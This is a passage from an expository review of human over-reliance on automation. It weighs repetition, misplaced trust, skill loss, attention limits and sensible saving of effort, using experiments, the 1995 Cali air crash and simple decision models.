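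The timing of people's reactions also departs from the rule, which predicts that they will avoid an option most strongly just after a bad outcome. *LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns* describes a "wavy recency effect" in human choices. Immediately after a rare event, people choose as if they had become less sensitive to it, and this sensitivity is lowest about three trials later. It then rises to a peak 12 to 15 trials after the event. If operators react the same way, they may rely on automation soon after a failure and become wary much later, though pressing buttons for small payoffs is very different from watching a machine go wrong.

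Other people's behaviour can add to the problem. *Underweighting of rare events in social interactions* (Plonsky, Roth and Erev, 2021) reports two experiments, with 312 participants, in which groups played a repeated game representing behaviour in a pandemic. In the basic version, people clearly preferred the reckless option. The paper argues that people favour whichever option is better most of the time, and become more reckless as they copy one another. Operators who see colleagues skip a check without harm may also learn from those successes.

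People can behave this way without thinking that failures are rare. Researchers have found that people may overestimate the probability of a rare loss when asked about it, yet choose as if it hardly ever happened. Skitka's participants likewise underestimated the aid's reliability but still followed many of its wrong directives.

A similar process in safety behaviour is called "learned carelessness". People who skip a precaution and come to no harm gradually stop taking it. Checking was worthwhile with the earlier machine that was right 95 per cent of the time, but an operator who skips a check saves effort and suffers no loss in at least 19 cases out of 20, so nearly every experience encourages the operator to keep skipping checks.

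In *The Development of Overtrust*, Ullrich, Butz and Diefenbach (2021) simulated this process with a robot that fed a cat. The 110 participants, mostly students and people with an academic background, imagined being on a 28-day safari. Each day they chose between a jungle trip, with pictures and interesting facts, and a dull drive to a village where they could check on the feeding and call for help if it had failed. They knew the cat could survive two and a half days without food. The robot worked for three weeks, then failed on three consecutive days in the fourth.

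Participants checked an average of 3.2 times in the first week, 2.6 times in the second and 2.3 times in the third. Their trust in the robot, on a scale from 0 to 10, rose from 5.0 before the trip to 7.8 after the third week. In the last week they checked 2.6 times, and trust fell to 3.4. By the end, 58 per cent of the cats had died. Before the trip, participants had seen good or bad customer reviews and a video of the robot succeeding or failing. These affected their initial trust, but had no significant effect on how often they checked or how many cats died. Participants' own experience seems to have influenced them more than the reviews and video did, as the repetition view predicts.

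The experiment can't show that success caused the fall in checking. Every participant experienced the same sequence, so there was no comparison group whose robot failed early. Participants may have checked less because the drive became more tedious. They also saw the feeding results only when they checked. A day on safari was pleasant but told them nothing about the cat, so they may have learned that safaris were enjoyable more than that the robot was reliable.

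The death rate doesn't measure over-reliance either, because the cat was imaginary and participants had no way of knowing how likely a failure was. The number of checks is better evidence. Under the rules of the game, checking every second day, or 3.5 times a week, should have been enough to save the cat. Participants averaged close to that in the first week, but well below it two flawless weeks later.

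### Repeating a choice whatever it brought

People may also stay with the automation simply because they used it last time. Switching takes effort, and they may not think about the choice again at all. A modeller can represent this tendency as a bonus, k, for the most recent choice. An operator who relied last time then relies again if

Q + k > value of manual control

In the earlier example, the failure left Q at −5.3, while manual control had a value of 0.2. To keep the operator relying on the automation, the bonus would have to be larger than 5.5, more than five times the reward for a success. If the penalty for the failure had been 3 instead of 30, Q would have fallen only to 0.11, and a bonus of 0.1 would be enough. Mere repetition is therefore a much more plausible reason for continuing after a small failure than after a disaster. The same model can include a value for information,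 so it can be used to compare repetition with the simplicity view.

Dzindolet and colleagues describe experiments by Lee and Moray that seem to show this kind of repetition. Participants ran a simulated orange juice pasteurisation plant for two hours a day over three days. They could control each of its three subsystems manually or automatically, and could easily switch between the two. One subsystem failed from time to time, but participants rarely switched, even after a failure.

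However, the subsystem failed under manual as well as automatic control. Switching would not have prevented the fault, so keeping the same mode may have been sensible. Repeating an earlier choice also does not always mean relying on automation. Some participants were inclined to use it and others preferred manual control, and both groups mostly kept to their choice.

### Habit under time pressure

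Time pressure could increase repetition by leaving people no time to consider an alternative. *Effects of Time Pressure on the Use of an Automated Decision Support*, by Boussemart, Donmez and colleagues, cites Luchins's 1942 work on problem solving for the claim that people in a hurry stick to one learned strategy even if it is not the best. Their own experiment supports this claim only indirectly.

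Eighteen people, mostly MIT students, were recruited to assign missiles to missions, and the results of 16 were analysed. Participants had five minutes to make a plan, either by hand or with an automated aid that produced an acceptable but usually imperfect one. In the high-pressure version, new orders reversed the priorities after three and a half minutes, leaving participants 90 seconds to make a new plan.

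The odds of calling on the automation were twice as high under time pressure (95 per cent confidence interval for the odds ratio, 1.16 to 3.42). The researchers also compared typical sequences of actions, such as browsing, evaluating and selecting, and found no significant change. People may have been locked into a strategy, or the experiment may have had too few participants to detect a change.

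Several participants said afterwards that they realised they should have used the automation when the orders changed, but had felt too much pressure to think straight and had stuck to working by hand. By contrast, an experienced US Air Force officer who was used to planning flights with a computer accepted the automated plan as good enough. The researchers observed that users like him changed their strategy little under pressure.

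These comments suggest that time pressure favours whichever method a person has practised. If so, time pressure could cause over-reliance in some people and under-reliance in others. This may be one reason earlier research had mixed results. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a paper on automation bias in computational pathology, reports that when time was short, people relied on automation more in some studies and less in others.

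### The Cali accident

On 20 December 1995, an American Airlines Boeing 757 flying from Miami to Cali, Colombia, hit a mountain during its approach. Four of the 163 people on board survived, according to the US Federal Aviation Administration's *Boeing 757-223*. Dzindolet and colleagues present the accident as a case of "overlearned behavior", though they wrongly report that everyone died. They write that the crew typed part of a radio beacon's code into the flight management system, the computer that steers the aircraft along a route, and selected the first beacon it offered. This was supervisory control, because the pilots entered the route and the computer flew it.

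The *Cali Accident Report*, by Colombia's civil aviation authority, Aeronautica Civil, confirms that a pilot selected the first beacon but gives a fuller explanation. The crew, already running late, accepted an offer to land straight in on a different runway. The two pilots made the decision in four seconds. They then had to find new charts, reprogram the computer and descend faster than planned, in the dark in a valley between mountains.

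Their approach chart marked a beacon called Rozo with the letter R. When one of the pilots entered R, the computer listed 12 beacons, starting with the nearest. Rozo was not among them, because the database held it only under its full name. The pilot selected the first on the list, Romeo, which was near Bogotá, 132 miles away. The autopilot turned the aircraft left, towards the mountains, as it continued to descend. It flew roughly east for about a minute before the crew turned back. The ground warning sounded 13 seconds before impact.

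Aeronautica Civil calls the choice of the first beacon a "logical assumption". Because the list ran from nearest to farthest, the first item would often have been the one a pilot wanted on an approach. A pilot could have learned to pick it through years of success or worked it out on the spot. The cockpit recording contains no sign that the pilots discussed the selection, so it can't show which of these happened. Airline policy required them to verify the coordinates and agree before changing course. The investigators attribute the missed verification mainly to the crew's self-imposed time pressure.

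The report's better evidence of repetition is that the captain had flown into Cali 13 times without incident. The investigators write that people repeatedly exposed to hazards can come to see them as routine and become less vigilant. This is close to learned carelessness, though it concerns the mountains more than the automation.

The captain also kept using the computer to look for another beacon, Tulua, which the aircraft had already passed. His earlier command to fly direct to Cali had removed Tulua from the displayed route. The investigators think he probably expected the confusion to clear up if he kept working with the computer, as it often does. This time it did not, and the search kept him from turning to the charts. Aeronautica Civil's list of probable causes includes the crew's failure to go back to basic radio navigation when the computer became confusing. The accident is a credible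 example of people persisting with a method that usually works, but it had many causes, so it is impossible to say how much repetition contributed.

### When lost practice makes reliance self-reinforcing

Past reliance can also change the operator's skill. Huang and Vishnoi (2026), in *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation*, model a person who repeatedly chooses between doing a task alone and delegating it to an AI. They track the person's skill, s, and the share of tasks delegated, p, both between 0 and 1:

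rate of change of s = s(1 − s)[(1 − p)(1 − s) − Dps]

rate of change of p = vp(1 − p)[(1 − s)² − (1 − m)²]

The factors s(1 − s) and p(1 − p) keep both quantities between 0 and 1. In the first equation, (1 − p)(1 − s) represents learning through practice, which is fastest when people do most tasks themselves and still have much to learn. Dps represents the skill they lose by delegating, and D sets the rate of loss. In the second equation, m is the AI's skill, and the two squared terms are the expected losses from working alone and from delegating. People delegate more when the AI does better than they do, and v sets how quickly they adjust.

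Suppose m = 0.5, D = 2, and a person with a skill of 0.4 delegates half their tasks. The first bracket is 0.5 × 0.6 − 2 × 0.5 × 0.4 = −0.1, so their skill is falling. The second is 0.36 − 0.25 = 0.11, so they are delegating more. With less practice, their skill falls further, which widens the AI's advantage and leads them to delegate still more.

This feedback makes the outcome depend on where people start. Huang and Vishnoi prove that the model has two stable outcomes, full skill with no delegation and full delegation with no skill. With the numbers above, two people who both start by delegating a third of their tasks end up at opposite extremes if one starts with a skill slightly above 0.5 and the other slightly below. If they had to keep delegating exactly a third, both would settle at a skill of 0.5, so the divergence arises because people adjust their reliance to recent performance.

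A better AI makes the low-skill outcome more likely, because more starting points then lead to it. Huang and Vishnoi also prove that people who start out less skilled than the AI eventually do worse than they would have without it, even if it helps them at first. This disadvantage shrinks towards zero for people who keep their skill, but lasts for those who lose it.

Operators may also keep relying on automation after it fails because they are out of practice at manual control. In the earlier example, manual control had a payoff of 0.2 and relying on the automation had an average payoff of −0.55. If lack of practice reduced the payoff from manual control to −1, relying would become the better choice. An operator could then be right to keep using the automation even after seeing it fail and knowing that it loses on average.

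In the model, people delegate more only while the AI performs better than they do. Each increase makes sense for the task at hand and is over-reliance only when the effect on their later skill is taken into account. Huang and Vishnoi intend the model to describe general patterns and have not fitted it to human data. Its extremes of perfect and zero skill are simplifications. In a variant where people also learn by studying the AI's work, those who delegate everything keep some skill, but the model still has two separate outcomes.

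### How much success is enough

Repeating what succeeded is usually a good policy, because success is evidence that the automation works. In some experiments, people who seem to become increasingly over-reliant may be learning the best strategy.

In *Adapting to Imperfect Automation*, Schuler and Yang gave 41 students 100 ten-second trials, each with two tasks. Participants used a joystick to keep a drifting circle on a target, for up to 10 points a trial, and reported whether a person appeared in any of four photographs, for up to 5. They could see only one task at a time. An automated aid announced "danger" or "safe" for the photographs. Its alarms were right 70 per cent of the time and its "safe" messages 84 per cent, but participants could learn this only from the feedback after each trial.

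Participants followed 29 per cent of alarms without looking at the photographs in the first 25 trials, and 54 per cent in the last 25. For "safe" messages, the figure rose from 44 to 65 per cent. The number of participants who followed more than nine in ten alarms unchecked rose from 4 to about 16, and the corresponding number for "safe" messages rose from 8 to 20.

The clear shift was towards always following the aid. About 15 participants ended at the other extreme, following fewer than one in ten alarms without checking, but this group had been slightly larger at the start. Schuler and Yang call this "extreme disuse", but their definition includes people who looked at the photographs nearly every time, so these participants had not necessarily rejected the aid.

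This did participants little harm. Their scores for detecting people hardly changed, while their average joystick score rose from 156 to 202 points per 25 trials. Some of that gain must have come from practice, but they also spent more time on the joystick task, which was worth more points.

Schuler (2024), in *Navigating Imperfect Automation*, calculated the best strategy for the same task and tested it on 125 people, with five versions of the aid. Participants scored an average of 3.97 fewer joystick points on trials where they looked at the photographs. A correct detection was worth at most 5 points, so participants who looked gained only about 1 point at most. Following an alarm that was right 67 per cent of the time would earn about 3.35 points on average. On these figures, participants should never have looked at the photographs, and should have followed alarms that were right more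 than half the time, ignored those that were right less often, and accepted every "safe" message.

People mostly shifted towards the response that had usually been right. When 67 per cent of alarms were right, the share they followed unchecked rose from 34 to 54 per cent. When only 18 per cent were right, that share fell from 26 to 6 per cent, and the share they ignored without looking rose from 8 to 36 per cent. The exception was the group whose alarms were right 46 per cent of the time, which followed more alarms when it should have ignored them. Despite these changes in behaviour, average trust ratings did not change significantly during the experiment.

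These participants were learning from results rather than blindly repeating what they had done before. If anything, they checked too much, since in the last quarter they still looked at the photographs for 40 to 65 per cent of alarms. But the calculation may exaggerate how much looking harmed their joystick performance. Participants chose when to look, and those who looked more often may have been worse with the joystick anyway.

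Success was a good guide here because participants saw the aid fail many times and lost at most 5 points each time. When failures are rare and serious, people need a much longer run of success before they can safely draw the same conclusion.

In the earlier example, where a failure means a loss of 30, relying is better than manual control only if the automation fails less than about 2.6 per cent of the time. Suppose an operator starts by assuming that every failure rate is equally likely. After n successes and no failures, the operator should put the chance of failure on the next use at 1/(n + 2). After ten successes this is still too high, at 8.3 per cent. The operator needs 37 successes in a row before relying makes sense, whereas someone following the learning rule needs only two. The rule counts only payoffs the operator has received, so a loss of 30 has no influence until it happens.

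Operators with good independent evidence, such as thorough test results, could reasonably rely on the automation sooner. But even those who wait for 37 successes can be misled by chance. If the automation actually fails 5 per cent of the time, about 15 per cent of operators will see 37 successes in a row and over-rely on the automation, even though their conclusion was reasonable given what they saw.

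## Two rival explanations: misplaced trust and sensible saving of effort

The trust explanation is that people rely on automation they think well of, and over-rely on it when they overrate it. For example, an operator who has seen the automation succeed 37 times in a row may keep relying on it because they now think highly of it. The effort explanation is that people leave automation unwatched because their attention is more useful elsewhere. On this view, part of what looks like over-reliance is good judgement.

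### Calibrated trust

Lee and See's trust explanation starts from the fact that operators cannot fully understand complicated automation. A driver can't inspect the software that steers the car, for example, and no manual covers every kind of roadworks. People therefore use trust to decide how far to rely on the system, and trust takes the place of supervision when they can't observe the system directly.

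Trust is well calibrated when it matches what the automation can do. Lee and See use "overtrust" for trust that exceeds the automation's capabilities, which leads to misuse, and "distrust" for trust that falls short of them, which leads to disuse. Trust can also have poor resolution, when it hardly varies even though capability varies a lot. For example, a driver's trust has poor resolution if they trust a system that fails on one bend in a thousand only slightly more than a system that fails on one in ten.

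Specificity is the property of trust that matters most in the roadworks. Trust has high functional specificity if the driver judges the lane-keeping and the emergency braking separately. It has high temporal specificity if it rises and falls with the automation's capability from moment to moment. A driver's trust in the steering assistance may match its record over the year, and the driver may still over-rely on it in the roadworks because that trust doesn't drop when the old lane markings appear.

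Lee and See describe three kinds of information that trust can rest on: performance (what the automation has done so far), process (how it works) and purpose (what its designers built it for). A driver who knows only that the car has taken thousands of bends correctly has no reason to be wary of roadworks, but one who knows that its camera follows painted lines can expect trouble there before anything goes wrong. The trust explanation therefore differs from reward learning, which changes behaviour only after a reward.

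Researchers are less sure how trust develops. Muir and Moray concluded in 1996 that operators' trust in a simulated pasteurisation plant began as faith, followed by a sense that the machine was dependable and then that it was predictable. Lee, Yamani and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting human-machine trust*, repeated the procedure with undergraduates and found that faith was not the best predictor of overall trust. FORRT's catalogue of replications lists this as a failed replication in its entry *Trust in automation. Part II*.

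### Trust against self-confidence

John Lee and Neville Moray found that people tend to use automation when they trust it more than their own ability to control the system manually, and to work manually when they are more confident in themselves. They used the simulated pasteurisation plant in which participants rarely switched between manual and automatic control, even after faults.

In the 1992 experiment, as described in *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (Yang, Schemanske and Searle, 2021), participants ran two pumps and a heater, and could set each to manual or automatic. They completed 10 training trials and 50 experimental trials over three days, and rated their trust on a ten-point scale after each trial. On trials 26 and 40 a pump failed to respond accurately. Trust rose slightly while the pump worked and fell sharply after each fault.

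Lee (1992), in *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, ran four experiments with the plant. In the second, he also asked about self-confidence and fitted a statistical model of how much people used each of the three automatic controllers. In simplified form, its idea is

use of automation rises with (trust − self-confidence) + personal bias

where the bias is a person's steady leaning towards automatic or manual control. If an operator rates their trust at 6 and their self-confidence at 8, they will tend to work manually. If they then control a pump badly and their self-confidence falls to 5, they will tend to switch to automatic, although they trust the controller no more than before. This helps to explain why people sometimes rely on automation they don't think much of. It also means that people can over-rely because they underrate themselves.

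The full model accounted for between 60.9 and 86.5 per cent of the variance in use of the controllers, and a third experiment with different faults gave similar results. Trust explains only part of this close fit, because the model also includes the personal biases and, as a time-series model, uses earlier values to predict later ones. Some of the fit may therefore come from people keeping the setting they already had, as the repetition view predicts. People may also come to trust a controller because they use it.

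### How trust goes wrong

Yang and colleagues tested whether two familiar errors of judgement distort trust. Outcome bias means judging a decision by how it turned out instead of by how good it was at the time. A contrast effect occurs when people judge something against what comes just before it or alongside it.

Seventy-five participants looked at 150 pictures for two seconds each. In each of 40 trials they then saw two pictures and chose the one they had seen before. An automated aid suggested left or right, after which participants gave a final answer and learned whether it was correct. They then rated their trust in the aid from 0 to 100. The aid was right 70, 80 or 90 per cent of the time, depending on the group.

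Right advice raised trust by an average of 1.2 to 1.9 points, and wrong advice lowered it by an average of 3.7 to 5.0. If the average gain is roughly 1.6 and the average loss roughly 4.3, total gains and losses balance when the aid is right about 73 per cent of the time. Above that level trust should climb, though more slowly as it nears the top of the scale. By the end, average trust was 57, 74 and 82 in the three groups, so people's trust followed the aid's reliability. We can't tell from these figures whether anyone trusted the aid too much, because a trust rating of 82 does not mean the person expects the aid to be right 82 per cent of the time.

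The researchers found outcome bias only after the aid's failures. When the aid contradicted a participant's correct first answer, trust fell by 5.0 points if the participant switched and by 3.7 if they kept their answer. After good advice, the final result did not significantly affect trust. If drivers react similarly, one who corrects the system's mistake in time will lose less trust in it than one who doesn't, because nothing bad happened. But the difference was only 1.3 points out of 100, and it may not reflect bias. Participants chose whether to switch, and those who kept their answer may already have expected the aid to be wrong, so its error gave them less reason to lower their trust.

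The contrast effect was clearer when the aid was right than when it was wrong. Right advice raised trust by 1.9 points when it led participants to correct a wrong first answer, and by 1.2 when their first answer was already right. Wrong advice lowered trust more when participants' first answer was right than when it was wrong, but this difference was only marginally significant. Yang and colleagues consider the contrast effect irrational, but a participant's own mistake is a sign that the picture was hard, and an aid shows more skill by getting a hard picture right than an easy one.

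### A robot that guessed

Evidence for misplaced trust comes from a University of California, Merced study, *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024), in which participants played the operator of an armed drone. They saw eight pictures of places for 650 milliseconds each, every one marked with a symbol for enemies or for civilian allies. One picture then returned without its symbol, and the participant said which symbol it had carried. A robot agreed or disagreed, and the participant chose again, then decided whether to fire a missile. Participants did this 12 times and never learned whether they had been right. The robot said it could be wrong, but not that it agreed or disagreed at random.

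When the robot disagreed, participants reversed their identification in 58.3 per cent of cases in the first experiment, with 135 people, and 67.3 per cent in the second, with 423. They reversed the resulting decision whether to kill in 61.9 and 66.7 per cent of cases. UC Merced's announcement, *Study* (2024), says about two-thirds of people changed their minds, but these are percentages of decisions, not people. Participants' first answers were right 72 per cent of the time in the first experiment and 65 per cent in the second. After the robot disagreed, accuracy fell to 54 and 41 per cent.

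The other explanations do not easily account for this result. Participants had nothing to check, and changing an answer took no less work than repeating it, so they saved no effort by following the robot. If they had simply been repeating what they did before, they would have kept their first answer. If they wanted the choice to feel settled, the robot did little to help. In the first experiment, those who switched were 49 per cent confident before the robot spoke and 48 per cent afterwards. In the second, confidence rose only from 50 to 54 per cent.

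Trust explains the result better. People who rated the robot as more intelligent reversed their decisions more often. In the second experiment, participants rated the robot's ability at the task at 3.78 out of 5 and their own at 2.85, and those who saw a wider gap in its favour were more likely to defer to it, as Lee and Moray's rule predicts. Social pressure seems to have played a smaller part, since people still changed their answers in 65 per cent of cases when a plain machine displayed its answer in a text box. However, participants rated the robot after the task, so some may have rated it highly to justify having followed it.

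It is less clear whether the participants were unreasonable. Anyone who knew that the robot was guessing should have ignored it, but the participants had little chance to find out. A robot that was right 90 per cent of the time would disagree with a person who was right 72 per cent of the time in about 32 per cent of trials, or roughly 4 out of 12. The random robot disagreed in about 6, and two extra disagreements are weak evidence that a robot is useless. The participants trusted the robot far more than its accuracy justified, mainly because they assumed at the start that it was good at the task.

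### When trust and reliance diverge

If trust causes reliance, people who trust automation more should rely on it more, but often they don't. Skitka's participants underestimated the aid's reliability and still followed its wrong directives. Schuler's participants changed how often they followed alarms while their trust ratings stayed much the same. Lee and See themselves report a conflicting result from Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman, who used a "complacency" scale to measure people's general tendency to trust automation. In one condition, high scorers detected 53.4 per cent of automation failures, while low scorers detected only 18.7 per cent. But Lancaster University's *Why relying on AI may lead to poor decision making* describes research suggesting that AI tools may more easily mislead people who view AI favourably.

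Lee and See reply that trust guides reliance without completely determining it, since workload, self-confidence and the effort of engaging the automation also matter. They suggest that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to what the automation can do, which would explain the result from the complacency scale. Feelings could matter too. In a gambling experiment they describe, healthy participants began to avoid the risky choices before they could say which ones were risky. If trust works partly this way, a questionnaire will not measure all of it.

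A study of railway signallers at work gives the trust explanation some support. Balfe, Sharples and Wilson (2018), in *Understanding Is Key*, observed experienced signallers in four British control centres for 90 minutes each and gave them a trust questionnaire. An automated system set the routes for trains but didn't show which route it would set next. Signallers could stop it from acting on a section of track or set a route before it did. Those who intervened more differed from those who intervened less on some aspects of trust. The strongest aspect was how well signallers felt they understood the system, whereas laboratory studies usually find that reliability matters most. The study can't show whether the differences in trust or in intervention came first, because signallers who intervene often may learn more about how the system behaves.

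If other factors, such as workload or self-confidence, can explain away every mismatch between trust and reliance, no result could count against the trust explanation. A fairer test is to change people's trust while keeping everything else the same. Ullrich and colleagues did this by showing participants good or bad reviews of the cat-feeding robot. The reviews changed initial trust but had no significant effect on how often people checked. Trust seems to matter most when people cannot check, as with Holbrook's robot, and less when they can.

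### Attention under load

Operators usually have several tasks at once, and attention given to one is taken from the others. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, base their account of over-reliance on this competition for attention. An operator with manual tasks and an automated one notices that the manual tasks often need action, while the automated one almost never does, so the operator attends more to the manual tasks and checks the automation less often. When the automation fails, the operator may be looking elsewhere, or may look at the display without taking in what it shows.

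Researchers call the resulting poor monitoring complacency, though the operator need not be lazy or smug. Parasuraman and Manzey conclude that it occurs when manual tasks compete with the automated one for attention, that it affects experts as well as novices, and that simple practice doesn't remove it. If excessive trust were the only cause, equally trusting operators should neglect the automation just as much when they had nothing else to do.

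Trust still matters, because operators need some reason to think they can leave the automation alone. In Lee's fourth experiment with the pasteurisation plant, operators monitored automation more often when they did not trust it. Attention and trust may therefore be two steps in the same process, in which workload determines how much operators have to neglect and trust influences which task they neglect.

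Parasuraman and Manzey treat this shift as a source of error, and the attention account does not establish that it is sensible. The account also doesn't require operators to weigh pros and cons. *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* (2000) describes a connectionist computer model, in which simple linked units learn from experience. The model reproduced the basic complacency effect and the influence of task complexity on it. Operators might likewise come to check a gauge less often through learning alone if it rarely shows a problem, as the repetition view would suggest.

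### The best rate of checking

Anyone who argues that the shift is sensible needs a standard for how often an operator should look, as Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki pointed out in 2000. *Complacency*, an Aerossurance article about safety investigations, quotes their complaint that to call behaviour complacent is "to blame the operator for failure to detect signals". An operator who looks at each instrument as often as they should will still miss some signals, because they cannot look at everything all the time. Moray and Inagaki therefore argue that researchers can demonstrate complacency only by showing that the operator checks less often than the best possible rate.

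A simple model shows how such a rate works. Suppose that a fault continues until the operator notices it and does damage at a rate of ℓ per hour. Faults occur f times an hour on average, each check costs c, and the operator checks every T hours. On average a fault goes unnoticed for half the interval, so the total cost per hour is

c/T + fℓT/2

The first term is the cost of checking and the second is the damage from unnoticed faults. The total is lowest when

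T = √(2c/(fℓ))

With c = 1, ℓ = 100 and one fault every 50 hours, the best interval is one hour. If faults occur a quarter as often, the best interval doubles to two hours.

Suppose an experimenter adds an unexpected fault that disappears after 15 minutes. An operator who keeps to the best schedule and checks once an hour has a three in four chance of missing it. This operator looks complacent by the usual measure, even though checking more often would have taken more effort than it was worth. The same problem arises outside the laboratory. The observers in the railway study recorded "quiet time" when signallers made tea or read a newspaper. Without knowing how often the system erred and how quickly delays built up, nobody could say whether a signaller was neglecting the job or judging well how much attention it needed.

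*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* works out a standard of this type for a flight simulation in which one of several tasks is automated. The model assigns a penalty to each way of dividing attention. When applied to published data, it gave a higher penalty to the monitoring of people whose automation had constant, high reliability. This counts against the effort explanation, but that conclusion depends on the model, whose best strategy is the same however reliable the automation is. In the calculation above, by contrast, people should check a more reliable machine less often.

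The payoffs in Schuler's experiment with the joystick and photographs allow a direct test against the benchmark for a single check. When 67 per cent of alarms were right and a correct detection was worth 5 points, looking at the photographs could gain at most 0.33 × 5 = 1.65 points, well below the estimated cost of 3.97. Even if alarms were right half the time, which would make them least informative, looking could gain at most 2.5 points.

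The true loss from looking may have been smaller, but even at 2 points, looking would have been worthwhile only for alarms that were right between 40 and 60 per cent of the time. Much of what an observer might call over-reliance was sensible, at least in this task.

### When misplaced trust is useful

Trusting a partner more than its record justifies may still bring benefits later. Collins and Juvina (2021), in *Trust Miscalibration Is Sometimes Necessary*, argue that people should sometimes depart from perfect calibration. Keeping trust in line with the record takes effort, and more of it as machines become more general and work in more varied settings. Perfect calibration can also close off opportunities, because a partner can't prove reliable unless someone relies on them. For example, two players who keep betraying each other in a repeated game have good reason for distrust, but they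 can stop only if one of them risks cooperating first.

Their experiment used an investment game with 44 online participants. In each of 120 rounds, a participant received 40 points and could keep them or send some to three partners. Half the participants were told the partners were people, and the other half were told they were computer programs. The points sent to each partner were multiplied by four. For the first 70 rounds, the partners returned three quarters of the multiplied amount, so sending 10 points brought back 30. After that, they returned a quarter on average, so sending 10 points brought back an average of 10. One partner was available in every round, another in about every third round and the last in about every sixth.

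Once the partners became less generous, participants reduced their trust in those they had trusted before and tried to build trust with those they had previously distrusted. Collins and Juvina interpret this new trust as useful over-trust, since nothing new in the partners' behaviour justified it. Participants who sent points in the later rounds could expect to get the same number back, so trying a different partner lost them no points on average and might have revealed a better one.

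This reasoning supports giving an aid another chance after a poor start. People in Kumar and colleagues' experiment who stopped asking a good AI for advice lost the chance to learn more about it. The reasoning does much less to justify relying on automation without ever checking it, because the benefit comes from seeing what the automation does. Trusting a person may also make them more trustworthy, but a driver's trust does not make a steering controller follow the right lane markings more often.

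### When checking is cheap

One objection to the effort explanation is that people follow wrong advice even when they could easily check it. In Skitka's flight task, accurate gauges were on the screen. If the gauges always showed when a directive was wrong, checking them was worthwhile as long as the effort was less than about 6 per cent of the harm from a wrong response.

Defenders of the effort explanation can answer that a student loses almost nothing from a wrong response in a simulated cockpit, and that 6 per cent of so small a loss doesn't justify even a glance. This is a fair point about many laboratory studies, but low stakes probably don't explain everything, because paying Marcoccia and colleagues' participants for accuracy only partly undid the effect of the AI's advice.

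The effort explanation also fails when stakes are high. Suppose that a check takes 1 unit of effort, catches nine errors in ten and could avert a loss equivalent to a million units. Skipping it makes sense only if the automation fails less than about once in 900,000 uses. A pilot who skips such a check may believe that failure is that unlikely, but then the pilot's mistake is misplaced trust in the automation. Saving effort also cannot explain why an operator who has already read a contradictory gauge follows the automation anyway, because that operator has already made the effort to check.

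### Where the predictions differ

The explanations overlap, but they predict different effects when one feature of the situation changes. The table below gives these predictions, assuming everything else stays the same. In the table, "default" means the mode in which the system starts. If people save effort sensibly, a lighter workload should free attention for checking. This prediction may not hold if, as Young and Stanton propose in *Attention and automation*, a person's capacity for attention shrinks when there is less to do. Operators with more spare time may then check no more than before.

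| Change | Simplifying information | Repetition | Misplaced trust | Saving of effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checking becomes cheaper | Little change unless the check also makes the choice simpler | Little change until operators try checking and find that it pays | Little change while trust stays high | More checking once the benefit exceeds the cost |
| The automation fails once | Little change if its message still settles the choice | Sharp fall in reliance if people learn from reward; little change if they merely repeat | Reliance falls with trust and recovers slowly | More checking only if the failure changes the estimate of reliability |
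| Workload falls | Less reliance if the decision itself becomes easier | Less reliance if habit depended on time pressure | No change unless self-confidence rises | More checking, unless attention shrinks too |
| The default changes from automatic to manual | Operators switch back if manual control makes the choice harder | Operators stay in manual if they merely repeat; they switch back if they learned to prefer the automation | Operators switch back if trust exceeds self-confidence | Operators switch back if the effort saved exceeds the effort of switching |

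## Whether the explanations can be told apart in choices between manual and automatic control

Suppose a plant operator can switch a pump between manual and automatic control and leaves it in automatic for 70 per cent of a shift. High trust could explain that figure, but so could a wish to save effort for the other pumps, a liking for the controller's simple display, or a tendency to leave the switch alone. The figure is an average that omits the order of the choices, what the operator knew at each one, and which mode the pump was already in. The explanations differ mainly on these points, so separating them requires a model of individual choices. Nearly all the work on this concerns traded control, where a switch makes each choice easy to record.

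### A model of single choices

One such model gives the probability of choosing automatic control as

P(automatic) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(V + I + R + B)))

This is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. V is the value the operator sees in automatic control minus the value they see in manual control. I is the extra appeal of automatic control because of the information that comes with it. R, the repetition term, is positive if the operator used automatic control last time and negative if they used manual. B is a constant bias towards one mode. If the four terms add up to 0, the probability is one half.

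Let V = −0.5, I = 0.4 and B = 0, and let R be 0.8 after automatic control and −0.8 after manual control. These numbers are invented for illustration. After automatic control, the total is 0.7 and the probability of choosing automation is about 0.67. After manual control, the total is −0.9 and that probability is about 0.29. Based on value alone, it would be 0.38 in both cases. The operator would therefore seem to value automation more after using it than after manual control, even though V is the same.

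Over many choices, this operator uses automatic control about 47 per cent of the time. An operator with the same V, no interest in information, no tendency to repeat and a constant bias of 0.36 would use it just as often. But the first operator switches modes about 31 times in 100 choices, and the second about 50 times.

### Terms that mimic one another

Counting switches does not separate every pair of causes. Suppose one operator overrates the automation from the start, while another rates it correctly but finds manual control tiring. Prior trust in the first case and effort in the second could each add 0.36 to the total at every choice, and the model would then predict the same behaviour for both operators. If the situation never changes, a researcher cannot distinguish the two causes however much data they collect. They have to change something that affects only one cause, or measure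 one separately.

The information term combines exploration with the wish for an easier choice now. A simple display is equally simple on every trial, so a preference for it looks like a constant bias. Exploration becomes less appealing as the operator learns, which could explain a fall in the use of automation over the first 20 trials. Misplaced trust could also explain that fall if experience corrects it.

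Both a tendency to repeat and slowly changing trust can produce long runs in one mode. Someone whose trust is high for one hour and low for the next will produce two long runs without any tendency to repeat. Pooling data across participants can also make it look as if people repeat their choices. If half the participants always prefer automatic control and the other half always prefer manual, each choice predicts the next perfectly, though nobody is choosing a mode because they used it last time. In Lee and Moray's pasteurisation plant, people did differ in which mode they preferred. Conversely, a modeller who leaves R out may mistake repetition for learning more from successes than from failures, because that would also make people stay with what they chose.

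### Recognition, appraisal and action errors

*Operators' automation usage decisions and the sources of misuse and disuse*, by Beck, Dzindolet and Pierce, distinguishes between recognition errors, in which the operator overlooks the manual or automatic mode, appraisal errors, in which the operator misjudges a mode's value, and action errors, in which the operator knowingly chooses the worse mode.

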